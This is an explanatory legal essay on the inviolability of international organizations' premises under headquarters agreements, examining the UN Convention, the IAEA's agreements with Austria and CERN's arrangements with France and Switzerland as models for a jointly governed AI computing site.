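# Inviolability of international organization premises: what headquarters agreements protect, and whether they could protect a shared AI cluster

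## What inviolability means and where it comes from

Inviolability of premises is a rule of international law that bars a country's officials from entering an international organization's site on its territory without the organization's consent. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, relies on it, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog in Vienna. Member states fund and govern such a site together, but it lies on the territory of only one or two of them, known as host states. A host state has the police and the courts, and its government may one day want a suspect, a file or a machine inside the building. A set of promises, most of them in treaties, bars it from entering. Several governments that wanted to run one large AI computing site together, without the host taking it over, would probably rely on the same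 promises, so their exact content matters.

### Organizations and headquarters agreements

This protection applies to international organizations, but international law has no agreed definition of the term. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only equates it with "intergovernmental organization". *Protection and Effective Functioning of International Organizations* (Dikker Hupkes, 2009) draws four criteria from the scholarly literature. An international agreement must create the body. The parties to that agreement, and most of the body's members, must be states or other international organizations. International law must govern the body, not the law of any one country. The body must also have at least one organ with a will separate from that of its members.

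A body can easily fail these criteria. If states set up a joint entity under the national law of one of them, it is not an international organization, however many governments back it. The International Committee of the Red Cross fails despite its public importance, because private persons founded it. The International Air Transport Association, a trade body for airlines, sent the Dutch foreign ministry long legal briefs arguing that it qualified, presumably for the tax privileges, but did not succeed.

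Three layers of law can protect a body that qualifies. The founding treaty usually has a general clause on immunities, and some organizations also have a separate multilateral convention on them. The details are in the headquarters agreement (or seat agreement), a treaty between the organization and the host state that settles matters such as where the site ends and who may let the police in. Other states are not parties to this agreement and derive no rights from it, so only the organization can invoke it against the host, even if a member state paid for half the buildings.

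### Why a host gives up this much

Under Article 105 of the UN Charter, the United Nations enjoys "such privileges and immunities as are necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". Under this principle, which lawyers call functional necessity, an organization gets the immunities it needs to do its work and, in theory, no others. Above all, it needs independence from its members, especially the host, whose officials can most easily reach its staff and files. Immunity also keeps the members equal. If the host could tax the organization, it would be collecting money that the other members had contributed.

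Much of the meaning of inviolability came from the older law of embassies. As early as 1885, states granted "inviolability" to an international commission for the Congo without defining the word, and Dikker Hupkes infers that diplomatic practice had already made its meaning clear. The justification differs, though, because an embassy represents a sovereign equal of the host, whereas an international organization represents no sovereign and has no territory. This is one reason modern lawyers reject extraterritoriality, the idea that an organization's premises lie outside the host state.

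A weakness of functional necessity is that somebody has to judge what is necessary, and judges in different countries have read the principle in contradictory ways. Dikker Hupkes sensibly argues that need determines which buildings count as premises, but that the ban on entry is then the same for a tribunal and a patent office. If the host could decide how much inviolability each organization required, the other members would soon stop trusting the rule.

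### Four protections that people confuse

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* in 1946. That convention and its 1947 sister treaty have often served as the model when a government invites a new organization to set up its headquarters, according to the Union of International Associations' edition of the 1947 treaty, *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988).

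The core protections are in Article II. Section 2 gives the UN, its property and its assets "immunity from every form of legal process", except where the UN has expressly waived it in a particular case. A waiver cannot extend to "any measure of execution", meaning the enforcement of a judgment. Section 3 provides that the "premises of the United Nations shall be inviolable". It also makes the UN's property and assets, wherever they are and whoever holds them, "immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of interference", whether by the executive, the courts or the legislature.

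| Protection | Place in the 1946 Convention | What the host may not do | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Article II, section 3 | Enter the site | The organization's consent to that entry |
| Property and assets | Article II, section 3 | Search, seize or requisition them, on or off the site | Section 3 names no exception |
| Legal process | Article II, section 2 | Let its courts hear a case or enforce a judgment against the organization | Express waiver, but never for enforcement |
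| Staff | Article V, sections 18 and 20 | Prosecute or sue officials over their official acts | Waiver by the Secretary-General |

These protections cover different situations. If the host holds a shipment of the organization's equipment at the port, or orders a contractor to hand over machines it is repairing, the clause on property applies but the inviolability of the premises does not. Immunity from legal process stops a supplier from suing over an unpaid bill, and even if the organization waives that immunity and loses the case, the supplier still cannot seize its bank account. Staff have the least protection. Ordinary officials are immune only for what they say and do in their official capacity, and the Secretary-General has a duty to waive even that immunity where it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

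An organization can also hold one protection without another. The protocol of the Nederlandse Taalunie, the Dutch-language union, makes its archives inviolable but does not cover its premises. In Switzerland, which hosts many of these bodies, the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lists inviolability and immunity from legal proceedings separately, and the government settles their scope case by case. Drafters who want all four protections should therefore list each one in the agreement.

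### Staying out, and keeping others out

Inviolability puts two duties on the host, the first of which is to stay out. For example, under the agreement between the Netherlands and the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes in The Hague, Dutch officials may not enter to perform any official duty unless the Court's Registrar, or a staff member the Registrar has named, agrees or asks them to come. A receptionist the Registrar has not named cannot, strictly speaking, consent to police entry. Consent given for one purpose does not cover another. Nobody may serve a writ or seize private property inside without the Registrar's consent, and the Dutch authorities must ensure that the Court does not lose any part of its premises against its will. Most Dutch agreements presume consent in a fire or similar emergency, and a few, such as the one with the International Organization for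 Migration, reserve the host's right to take security precautions.

How an agreement defines the premises can matter as much as the ban on entry. Most headquarters agreements define them by function, as whatever buildings or parts of buildings the organization uses for its work, regardless of who owns them. If the organization shares a building with private companies, inviolability does not cover the companies' floors and usually does not cover the lobby or stairs. Some agreements instead define the premises by maps or land registry numbers, which is less flexible but leaves less room for dispute.

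Inviolable premises are still subject to the host's law. Dikker Hupkes gives the example of a demonstrator who climbs an organization's fence and vandalizes something inside. Dutch criminal law applies to the act, and the police may arrest him once he steps back onto the street, but they need permission to remove him from the grounds. An organization can override the host's rules only where its agreement grants that power, as the ICC's does. Organizations that have used the power have mostly displaced inspections and enforcement rather than the substance of the rules. Organizations also take on duties in return, typically a duty not to shelter fugitives, but their premises remain inviolable even if they break such a duty.

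The host must also protect the site from everyone else. Section 3 of the United Nations Convention does not mention this duty, so the detail has to come from elsewhere. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Basic principles governing a headquarters agreement*, which set out the member states' terms for the Dutch to accept, required "all the effective and adequate measures necessary" for the security of the Court, its premises and the immediate vicinity. Other Dutch agreements require only due diligence, and some contain no express duty to protect. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held by ten votes to one, as Middle East Eye reported, that Israel must "respect and ensure respect" for the immunities of UN premises and officials, which goes beyond a duty to stay away.

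The two duties can conflict. Police who see a mob climb over the wall must defend the building, but they may not follow the mob inside until someone with authority consents. Presumed consent exists largely to resolve this conflict.

### Treaty or custom

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Customary international law grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that has signed nothing. Whether inviolability is also a customary rule matters in practice when an organization moves in before its headquarters agreement is ready, or when the host cancels the agreement. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's Act, for instance, the government may rescind an agreement or revoke immunities if it finds abuse, but the Act does not affect immunities that international law itself confers.

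Scholars disagree about how much protection premises would have without a treaty. Iain Scobbie wrote that organizations are entitled to inviolable premises under customary international law, and reported finding no challenge to that view. Others derive the right from legal personality, so that any organization able to act under international law would have it automatically. Leonardo Díaz-González, who studied the subject for the UN's International Law Commission, leaned this way. Jan Klabbers says the many treaties may point to a customary duty to grant immunities, but he takes no position on premises in particular. In 1969 a legal committee of the Council of Europe doubted that purely technical or administrative organizations needed inviolable premises, and suggested that protected archives might sometimes be enough. That doubt would apply to a shared laboratory or computing centre.

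Hundreds of near-identical clauses may show that states think the law requires inviolability, or equally that they think premises are not inviolable until a clause says so. Dikker Hupkes admits that the first belief is hard to establish, but still concludes that the rule covers every international organization in the Netherlands. That conclusion fits poorly with his view that the gap in the Taalunie's protocol is evidence that its drafters did not consider the premises inviolable.

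Later practice has not settled whether inviolability is customary law. In *The UN in the Line of Fire* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Kunyang Li examines what governments told the ICJ about UN premises in armed conflict before the court's 2025 opinion. Li finds wide agreement that the premises remain inviolable during conflict, but does not decide whether this reflects an emerging custom or an agreed reading of the 1946 Convention. The distinction hardly matters for the UN, because nearly every state is party to the Convention, but a new organization with a handful of members should treat custom as a fallback that its host would contest.

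### What an organization can do when the host comes in anyway

An organization in a dispute with its host usually protests to the foreign ministry first, then negotiates. The ICJ regards cooperation and good faith as the essence of the relationship between host and organization, so both sides are legally obliged to try to negotiate a settlement. If negotiation fails, many headquarters agreements provide for arbitration. Under the ICC's agreement, if the Court and the Netherlands disagree over whether a Dutch law conflicts with the Court's own rules for its premises, the Court's rule prevails until the dispute is settled.

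The 1946 Convention sends disputes to the ICJ unless the parties agree on another method. Only states can be parties to a case there, so when the UN itself is in dispute with a member, section 30 provides for an advisory opinion, a legal answer that the ICJ gives to a UN body. Such opinions are not binding in themselves, though they carry considerable authority (Global Issues, *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory*, 2025). Under section 30, however, both sides agree in advance to accept the opinion "as decisive". An organization outside the UN system cannot request an advisory opinion.

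Court rulings can also be slow, as the dates in the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025) show. The General Assembly asked its question on 19 December 2024, "with the utmost urgency". In January 2025 Israel told UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, to leave its East Jerusalem premises by the 30th. The Court gave its opinion almost nine months after that deadline. Because the Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were, the judges did not rule on whether Israel had broken them.

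Reciprocity also protects embassies. A government that storms an embassy exposes its own diplomats abroad to the same treatment, which is a major reason states mostly obey diplomatic law. International organizations lack this protection because they receive no ambassadors from their hosts whom they could mistreat in return.

None of these remedies gives an organization a force that can defend its premises. Under the principles for the ICC's headquarters agreement, the Court may ask the Dutch police to keep order on its premises. It may also arm its own guards within the limits of Dutch firearms law, but it must give the Dutch government each armed guard's name and the type, calibre and serial number of the weapon.

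## The IAEA in Vienna

The IAEA and Austria signed their headquarters agreement on 11 December 1957 and began applying it on 1 January 1958, two months before it entered into force. The Agency printed it in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), along with six supplements on subjects such as turnover tax and a staff commissary. The agreement has about ten sections on premises, compared with one sentence in the UN's 1946 Convention. It is a good example of how much a host can promise in writing, and of what a determined host could still do.

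### Austria still owns the buildings

Under section 3 of the headquarters agreement, Austria grants the Agency "the permanent use and occupation" of a seat, and the two sides define its boundaries in supplementary agreements. The grant does not transfer ownership. The first seat was a group of buildings in central Vienna. Under a supplement of June 1958, Austria altered the buildings at its own expense and charged one schilling a year in rent. Austria gave up any right to revoke the arrangement, but the Agency could leave on six months' notice.

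The Agency now works in the Vienna International Centre, an office complex it shares with UN bodies. The Burghauptmannschaft Österreich, a federal property office, says in *UNO-City* that it represents the republic as the building's owner and has no other obligations there. In shared buildings, the lobby and stairs often fall outside any one organization's premises. Austria, the UN and the Agency avoided that gap with a 1979 agreement that makes the common area part of each organization's permanent seat. The UN's industrial development body has published the agreement (UNIDO, 1979).

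Austria has given up an owner's usual rights to enter the building and evict the tenant. Under section 2, its authorities must do whatever is necessary to ensure that nobody dispossesses the Agency of any part of the seat without the Agency's express consent. The headquarters can move only if the Agency decides to move it.

### Extraterritorial in name

Austria "recognizes the extraterritoriality of the headquarters seat" in section 7(a), but the complex is still in Austria and subject to Austrian law by default. Under 7(b), Austrian law applies within the seat unless the agreement provides otherwise or the Agency has made its own rule. Under 7(c), Austrian courts have jurisdiction over acts and transactions there, again unless the agreement provides otherwise. The Agency therefore has to point to a particular clause or rule whenever it claims to be exempt.

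A later agreement supports this. The preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban organization, the CTBTO, has its offices in the same complex. Its *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization*, made after the 1996 test-ban treaty, has almost the same sentence with "inviolability" in place of "extraterritoriality". The clauses on Austrian law and courts that follow are practically identical. Perhaps Austria was withdrawing something it had granted in 1957, but it is hard to say what, because the rules on law, courts and entry hardly changed.

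Some ordinary events show how this works:

- **Crimes.** An Austrian court can try someone for a theft in an Agency office, but the police need the Director General's consent to collect evidence inside.
- **Births.** A child born in the building is born in Austria. Austrian law decides how the parents register the birth and whether the place of birth has any effect on nationality.
- **Contracts.** If a caterer and one of its cooks fall out over a contract they signed in the canteen, they can go to an Austrian court like anyone else. If the caterer's quarrel is with the Agency, section 19 gives the Agency the same immunity from legal process as the UN has. Section 50 therefore obliges the Agency to provide some other way to settle private disputes.

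Because the land is Austrian, a foreign state harmed by something the Agency did in Vienna might blame Austria. In section 46, Austria and the Agency agree that hosting the seat gives Austria no international responsibility beyond what it would bear as a member of the Agency. This protects Austria against the Agency, but it does not bind a foreign state that did not sign the agreement.

### Rules the Agency makes for itself

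Section 8 empowers the Agency to make regulations for its seat. If an Austrian law conflicts with one of them, the law does not apply within the seat to the extent of the conflict. The agreement's definition of Austrian law includes the federal constitution, so on paper an Agency regulation could displace a constitutional rule within the seat.

The Agency can only make regulations that establish conditions necessary for "the full execution of its functions". A rule that let staff ignore Austrian family law, for example, would be hard to justify on that ground. Austria's fire and sanitary regulations also continue to apply where it is reasonable to apply them. However, the Agency does not need Austria's prior approval for its regulations and only has to inform the government of them "from time to time".

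The most valuable part of section 8 for the Agency is its rule on disputes. Suppose Austria required all server operators to keep logs for the police, and the Agency forbade its staff to do so. If Austria objected that the Agency did not need this rule for its work, and the two sides could not settle the matter, they would have to go to arbitration. Until the arbitrators decided, the Agency's rule would apply instead of the Austrian law. The Agency's claim that the two conflict is enough to suspend the Austrian law, so delay favours the Agency. The ICC has a similar rule in The Hague.

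An organization could abuse such a power by claiming conflicts too freely. If Austria suspected abuse, it could demand consultations under section 48 and then go to arbitration. The Agency also has reason to use the power sparingly, because it needs Austria's everyday cooperation on visas, policing and electricity.

### Who may enter, and what Austria may take

Section 9 works like the ICC's clause on entry, except that the Director General gives consent instead of the Registrar. It binds anyone exercising public authority in Austria, including police, building inspectors and bailiffs. The Director General can designate another officer to act for him and can attach conditions, so he could admit two detectives to a single room for an hour. Serving court papers on the site also requires his express consent.

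Unlike most Dutch headquarters agreements, the IAEA's does not presume consent to enter in a fire. Strictly speaking, firefighters would need consent from the Director General or his delegate before going in, even though section 12 lists fire protection among the services that Austria must help to supply at the Agency's request. Under the CTBTO's agreement, officials may presume permission in a fire or a life-threatening emergency, but must leave at once if the organization asks them to. The Agency could get much the same result by giving the fire brigade consent in advance.

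In return, the Agency must not let its seat become a refuge for people avoiding arrest under Austrian law, extradition by Austria, or service of court papers.

Section 20 protects the Agency's property in almost the same words as the 1946 Convention. A minister cannot requisition the Agency's equipment in an emergency, a judge cannot order a search of it, and parliament would breach the agreement if it passed a law to nationalize it. Section 1 defines property broadly to include anything the Agency owns, holds or administers for its statutory functions, so a machine on loan from a member state has the same protection as one the Agency bought.

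The Agency's archives are inviolable wherever they are. The 1957 definition of archives lists manuscripts, films and sound recordings but not computer files, although the list is open-ended. The CTBTO's agreement expressly protects computer-based communications and the use of encryption. The IAEA might be able to claim the same terms, because section 49 requires Austria to offer the Agency any better terms it gives to another intergovernmental organization.

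Austrian staff at first had weaker protection than the files. Beyond a few guaranteed benefits, which did not include immunity for official acts, the 1957 text gave them immunities only to the extent that international law, "as accepted by the Government", recognized them. Austria could therefore decide how far it was free to take legal action against its own citizens over their work for the Agency. A 1970 change, included in the amended text of the *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Republic of Austria* (1957), guarantees Austrian officials immunity for their official acts. Local workers paid by the hour still do not count as officials.

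### Police, electricity and water

The Agency relies on Austria for its security. Under section 10, the Austrian authorities must exercise due diligence to keep out intruders and prevent disturbances near the seat, and provide whatever police protection the boundary requires. If the Director General asks, they must also send enough police to keep order inside. Due diligence requires a proper effort, so a break-in alone would not show that Austria had broken the agreement.

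Section 12 requires the authorities, when the Director General asks, to use their powers to ensure that the seat has electricity, water, sewerage, gas, telephone lines, refuse collection and snow removal from public streets. If the authorities supply electricity, gas, water or heat, or control the price, the Agency pays no more than the lowest comparable rate charged to Austrian government offices. The Director General must let repair crews in to work on pipes and cables when the utilities ask.

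If supplies fail or seem likely to fail, Austria must treat the Agency's needs as "of equal importance with those of essential agencies of the Government", so the Agency would not get priority over those agencies in a shortage. The promise also depends on the authorities' powers, which may be more limited where a private company supplies the electricity. Section 12 does not require either side to keep a reserve supply. These terms are probably adequate for an office complex, but an AI cluster would need firmer ones because it uses so much electricity.

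Austria could also make the seat unusable without sending an official inside, by withdrawing the police and cutting off the power, as UNRWA's experience in East Jerusalem suggests. Doing so would clearly breach sections 10 and 12, but the Agency would have to work without police protection or electricity while it argued its case. Dikker Hupkes describes it as a basic rule that a host must take all appropriate measures to ensure that an organization can function effectively, and treats inviolability as arguably one consequence of that rule. On this view, the promises of police and electricity are as fundamental as the ban on entry. Section 52 supports this view, because it requires the agreement to be interpreted in the light of its main purpose, to enable the Agency to do its work in Austria "fully and efficiently".

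### Security, arbitration and the way out

Many governments would want an exception for national security, and section 47 gives Austria a narrow one. If Austria thinks it must take security precautions that affect any part of the agreement, it has to approach the Agency "as rapidly as circumstances allow", and the two must then agree on the measures, which must not harm the Agency's independence or proper working. The quoted phrase governs how soon Austria must approach the Agency and does not allow it to act alone in the meantime, though in an emergency Austria might argue that circumstances had not allowed it to ask first. Some Dutch agreements reserve the host's right to take precautions, which protects the organization much less.

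Under section 51, disputes that the parties cannot settle by negotiation or another agreed method go to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. The Director General picks one, the Austrian foreign minister picks another, and those two choose a chairman. If they cannot agree within six months, either side can ask the President of the ICJ to choose. This fallback covers only the chairman, which is a serious gap. If the foreign minister never appointed his own arbitrator, nobody else could do it for him under section 51. There is also no deadline for the ruling and no means of enforcing it.

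Austria cannot end the headquarters agreement by giving notice. Under section 52, the agreement lapses only if both sides consent or if the permanent headquarters leaves Austria, and under section 2 only the Agency can decide to leave. Any change to the text also needs mutual consent. General treaty law might let Austria end the agreement if the Agency committed a serious breach. By contrast, a member state can leave the Agency's general agreement on privileges and immunities with a year's notice, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975). That general agreement does not limit the privileges that a state grants because it hosts the headquarters. Section 52 also makes the federal government ultimately responsible for the duties of every Austrian authority, so it cannot blame the city of Vienna for a failure to provide police or water.

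### The laboratories at Seibersdorf

The Agency also runs laboratories at Seibersdorf. A sponsored article, Vindobona's *IAEA Laboratories in Seibersdorf*, gives their distance as about 35 kilometres south of Vienna. The laboratories handle radioactive material, so Austria had more reason to worry about them than about offices. Austria and the Agency signed a separate agreement in 1982, which has been in force since 1985. The Agency published it as *The Text of an Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1990).

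Article I makes the laboratories part of the headquarters seat, so they have the same formal status as the offices, including the ban on entry without consent. The agreement then adds terms that the offices do not have:

- The Agency and Austria must agree on safety measures based on Austrian legislation and international standards, and either side can demand an update when those change.
- Either side can also demand a joint inspection, in which Austrian officials tour the laboratories together with Agency staff and both may bring experts.
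- The Agency must report any incident that may involve a radiation danger without delay. If it cannot control an incident that poses a grave and imminent danger to people or property, Austrian officials may enter to take the necessary measures, and consult the Agency as soon as possible afterwards.

The last of these is the main exception to the Director General's control over entry. It applies only when the danger is grave and imminent and the Agency is unable to deal with it. No one is expressly assigned to decide when the Agency has lost control, so in practice the officials at the gate would probably decide, and any dispute would come later. The exception covers any incident that meets this test, not only those involving radiation.

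The agreement also lets victims of a nuclear accident get compensation without entering the Agency's premises or suing the Agency, which is immune from legal process. Austrian law governs liability for nuclear damage, and the Agency must carry insurance that lets victims sue the insurer directly in Austrian courts. Austria guarantees the compensation and can claim from the Agency any payments that the insurer does not reimburse. Disputes over such claims go to arbitration under section 51.

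### Lawsuits, but no recorded dispute over entry

Neither the published agreements nor the Austrian court rulings on them record a dispute over officials entering the Agency's seat. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the two sides could have settled one privately through the foreign ministry.

On 8 June 2021, Austria's Constitutional Court ruled on a request, arising from a lawsuit, to strike down parts of the headquarters agreement as unconstitutional (gesetzefinden.at, 2021). The lawsuit concerned only the Agency's own immunity, so the court held that the challenge to the immunity of Agency staff was inadmissible (JUSLINE). It also found the request too narrow and pointed to the inviolability of the seat in section 9.

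A parallel ruling on OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, also based in Vienna, makes the reason clearer. In JUSLINE's *RS Vfgh 2020/11/25 SV1/2019 ua* (2020), the court rejected requests to strike down a clause of OPEC's agreement because the applicants had not challenged the rules on delivering court papers. Nobody can validly serve a claim on OPEC's premises without its consent. Inviolability thus gives an organization a second defence against lawsuits, because even if it lost its immunity from legal process, a claimant might be unable to start the case.

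The OPEC ruling did not settle whether such immunities are constitutional, and a wider request might still succeed. Austrian courts might then stop applying the clause, but Austria would still owe the Agency immunity, because a state cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach of a treaty.

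## CERN on the French-Swiss border

CERN deals with two host governments, while the IAEA deals with one. CERN's site near Geneva crosses the border into France, and its largest particle accelerators run through tunnels under both countries. It therefore has to work with two police forces, two radiation regulators and two outside fire services. A shared AI cluster would probably resemble CERN more than the IAEA's offices in Vienna, because it too would consist of expensive equipment that nobody could move quickly.

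### Which treaties apply at the site

CERN's founding convention of 1953 put its seat in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council settled the laboratory's legal status in the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche Nucléaire* (1955). When CERN outgrew the Swiss site, France leased it 40 adjoining hectares for a symbolic rent and signed its own agreement with CERN on 13 September 1965. The two revised that agreement in June 1972, after France had promised another 411 hectares for a new accelerator. According to Senator Taittinger's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1972), the revision extended CERN's special status from the leased plot to all of France. France also wanted to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss terms.

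On the same day in 1965, France and Switzerland signed a treaty, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (Swiss Federal Council, 1965). Under it, Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of the site and French law on the French part, except where the agreements with CERN provide otherwise. Each country's officials may normally act only on their own side. CERN is not a party to this convention.

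CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization for Nuclear Research* (2004) does not govern the laboratory, although it is the text that looks most like a general charter. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 22 parties to it, and neither France nor Switzerland is among them. The member states wrote it mainly for countries other than the two hosts. CERN Courier (2004) reported that CERN already had international status in its host states, and that the Protocol would make it simpler to move staff and materials between the other countries. CERN told its staff in 2007 that, before the Protocol, only the hosts had officially recognized its capacity to sign contracts, own property and go to court.

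Even if the host states joined the Protocol, their own agreements with CERN would come first. Under Article 22, the Protocol does not limit any agreement CERN has with a state because its headquarters or laboratories are there, and that agreement prevails in a conflict. This matters because some of the Protocol's terms are better for CERN than the Swiss ones and others are worse.

### What Switzerland promised in 1955

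Under Article 3 of the Swiss agreement, CERN's grounds and premises are inviolable, and no agent of the Swiss public authorities may enter them without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorized representative. Article 6 protects CERN's property, wherever it is, from search, requisition and other interference in much the same terms as the UN's 1946 Convention, and contains no exceptions. The equivalent provision in the Protocol does not mention searches, and it allows officials to interfere with a CERN vehicle after an accident or with an employee's salary that a court has ordered CERN to pay to a creditor.

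Only CERN's Council, on which the member states sit, or someone it has delegated can waive the immunity from legal process, but the Director-General can let the police in without asking the Council. A host that wanted access would therefore have to persuade only one person. An organization worried about pressure on its director could require the member states to approve any entry other than a rescue.

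In 1973 the Swiss government narrowed Article 3 because CERN was about to spread over a much larger area and the Swiss did not want to make open countryside inviolable. In CERN's *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973), the two sides agreed that the article covers enclosed land, buildings and underground installations. Taittinger describes the same limit in the French agreement. The new accelerator was to lie about 40 metres underground on average, so the police can walk across a field above the tunnel but need consent to climb down a shaft. If CERN put a transformer in that field, Article 3 would not keep anybody away from it, although Article 6 would still forbid the authorities to take it. A computing site would need a fence around its substations and cooling plant as well as its halls.

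The 1955 agreement contains much less than Austria's agreement with the IAEA. It does not oblige Switzerland to police the perimeter or guarantee electricity or water. It also gives Switzerland some control over CERN's staff through military service. CERN and the government agree on a short list of Swiss officials who are excused because of their jobs, but in a mobilization CERN can only ask the authorities to defer the call-up of other Swiss officials.

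If the two sides cannot settle a dispute about the agreement by talking, Article 28 allows either to take it to a tribunal of three, chosen in much the same way as the arbitrators under the IAEA's agreement with Austria. The parties were supposed to set up this tribunal as soon as the agreement took effect. If they did not, either can block a case by refusing to name its member, because nobody else can fill the seat. The IAEA's agreement has the same gap. Under the Protocol, if one side has not named its arbitrator within two months of a request, the other can ask the President of the ICJ to do it. The Protocol also makes the award final and binding, which the 1955 text does not expressly do. Neither provision applies to the two host states, which are the most likely to need them.

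### Police and inspectors from two countries

The border runs through CERN's laboratory, which complicates policing. If a thief steals a laptop on the French side and walks to an office on the Swiss side, French police cannot normally follow. In urgent cases, an annex to the 1965 convention lets them follow, arrest the suspect and seize the stolen goods or evidence. They must then hand the suspect and the seized items over to Swiss officers, who can hold the suspect for 48 hours while France prepares an extradition request. The French police may fire their weapons only in self-defence.

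France and Switzerland gave this permission to each other, and they cannot waive CERN's rights by agreement between themselves. Article III of the convention accordingly requires officers who cross the border to respect CERN's rights under both host agreements, so they would still need the Director-General's consent. An exchange of letters in 1965, printed with the convention, forbids CERN to shelter people wanted by the courts but expressly leaves Article 3 of the Swiss agreement intact.

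Labour inspectors have wider access. Many contractors work on both sides of the border, sometimes in the same shift, so since 2014 each service contract has been subject to one country's rules on matters such as working hours, minimum wages and workplace safety. CERN determines in advance which country's rules apply, based on where most of the work will take place. Inspectors from both countries may visit any part of the site to check compliance, again without prejudice to the host agreements. The inspectors are checking the contractors as employers, not CERN.

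Radiation is a more sensitive matter, because there CERN itself is the body under scrutiny. For years France and Switzerland supervised it under separate agreements, and different rules applied to the two halves of a single machine. A paper that CERN (2010) put to its Council pointed out that the installations form one technical unit and need one set of rules. The three parties then signed the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), which works as follows:

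1. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the two regulators certify that these offer guarantees equivalent to their national regulations.
2. The regulators propose dates and subjects for the year's visits, and all three parties agree on them at a joint meeting. They hold at least two such meetings a year.
3. Inspectors tour the installations, together if they wish, and may bring experts. The parties can arrange extra visits if circumstances demand.
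4. After each visit the regulators send a letter with any observations and requests, and CERN has to answer it.

By agreeing to the programme of visits, CERN in effect gives the consent that Article 3 requires. The regulators can ask for changes, but the agreement does not let them fine CERN or order it to do anything. The French regulator does have such powers at ITER, the fusion project in southern France, where French nuclear safety law applies. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), published by the French regulator ASN, describes the result as a formal framework for monitoring that recognizes CERN's special nature as an international organization.

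The host states do have power over what enters and leaves the site. CERN needs their permits to import or export radioactive material and depends on them to dispose of its radioactive waste. Either government could hinder CERN's work by processing the paperwork slowly, without entering a building.

### Entry in an emergency

If a fire had broken out in a Swiss tunnel in 1990 and nobody could reach the Director-General, it would have been unclear whether the Geneva fire brigade could enter. The 1955 agreement contains no provision for such an emergency, and the treaties on embassies and consulates conflict on this point. The Protocol, had it existed and bound Switzerland, would have allowed entry under Article 3(3), which lets officials treat the Director-General's authorization as granted if a fire or other disaster requires prompt protective action and it is not practicable to seek express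 consent.

| Text | Entry without express consent in an emergency | Applies at CERN's site? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Switzerland and CERN (1955) | No rule | Yes, on the Swiss part |
| Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) | No exception | No, it covers embassies |
| Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) | Officials may assume consent in a fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action | No, it covers consulates |
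| CERN Protocol (2004) | As for consulates, but only if asking is not practicable | No, neither host is a party |
| Rescue agreement between France, Switzerland and CERN (2016) | Consent counts as given to rescue services if people or a host's security are in danger | Yes, on both parts |

Dikker Hupkes collects the arguments over whether authorities may enter in an emergency when an agreement doesn't address it. A. S. Muller thought that, for practical purposes, the emergency clauses in so many agreements express a general rule. In 1951, Michael Brandon went further, arguing that the UN's agreement with the United States, which has no such clause, implies consent to entry after an act of God, and even where the authorities honestly believe that someone is about to commit a crime inside. Jean Duffar suggested a narrower presumption of consent, for organizations that do dangerous work or lack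 an adequate security service of their own, and admitted that it was controversial. CERN would meet the first condition because of the radiation, but probably not the second, because it has its own fire brigade.

The case against presuming consent to enter in a fire rests largely on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Its drafters debated a fire exception and rejected it as too great a limit on inviolability. When states wanted such an exception two years later, they wrote it into the consular treaty. Dikker Hupkes concludes that a host may presume consent only where a text provides for it. He does not accept that the host's duty to protect the premises implies a right to enter them, and advises the parties to settle the matter in advance in a side letter.

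His conclusion fits the Swiss agreement well, because Article 3 requires express consent, which rules out presumed consent. CERN would not have sued the firemen, but the rule matters in the unusual case where a host uses a small fire, or a rumour of one, as a reason to look around. Under an ordinary emergency clause, the host's officials are the first to judge whether an emergency exists, and Dikker Hupkes thinks later reviewers should presume that they judged properly unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Some of the clauses for courts in The Hague give officials more discretion by also covering emergencies that they have reasonable cause to believe are about to occur.

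General international law also excuses some breaches committed out of necessity, but a fire chief deciding whether to enter can hardly rely on that.

According to the French foreign minister Le Drian (2018), *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord sous forme d'échange de lettres*, CERN's 57 firefighters and medical staff handled nearly all rescues on the site, and the fire service of the neighbouring French department came in about five times a year. In 2017 it came four times, three times to help with a fire and once to deal with pollution. Le Drian wrote that the host states could also step in on their own initiative in exceptional cases, although no specific legal framework covered this until 2016. This practice could be evidence for Muller's general rule, or it could be a convenient habit that nobody had examined. The governments' decision to write a treaty makes the second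 explanation more likely.

Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2016), a treaty in force since August 2017, CERN normally decides how serious an emergency is and calls for help. But the hosts' rescue services can come uninvited after a serious accident, fire or similar event that requires immediate measures and endangers people or the security of a host state. The Director-General's consent then counts as given, and the services must tell CERN without delay.

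These conditions differ from the Protocol's. Rescuers do not have to try to reach the Director-General first, but a fire that threatens only equipment does not meet the test, however expensive the equipment. The presumption covers only rescue services, so a detective cannot rely on it to follow firefighters inside.

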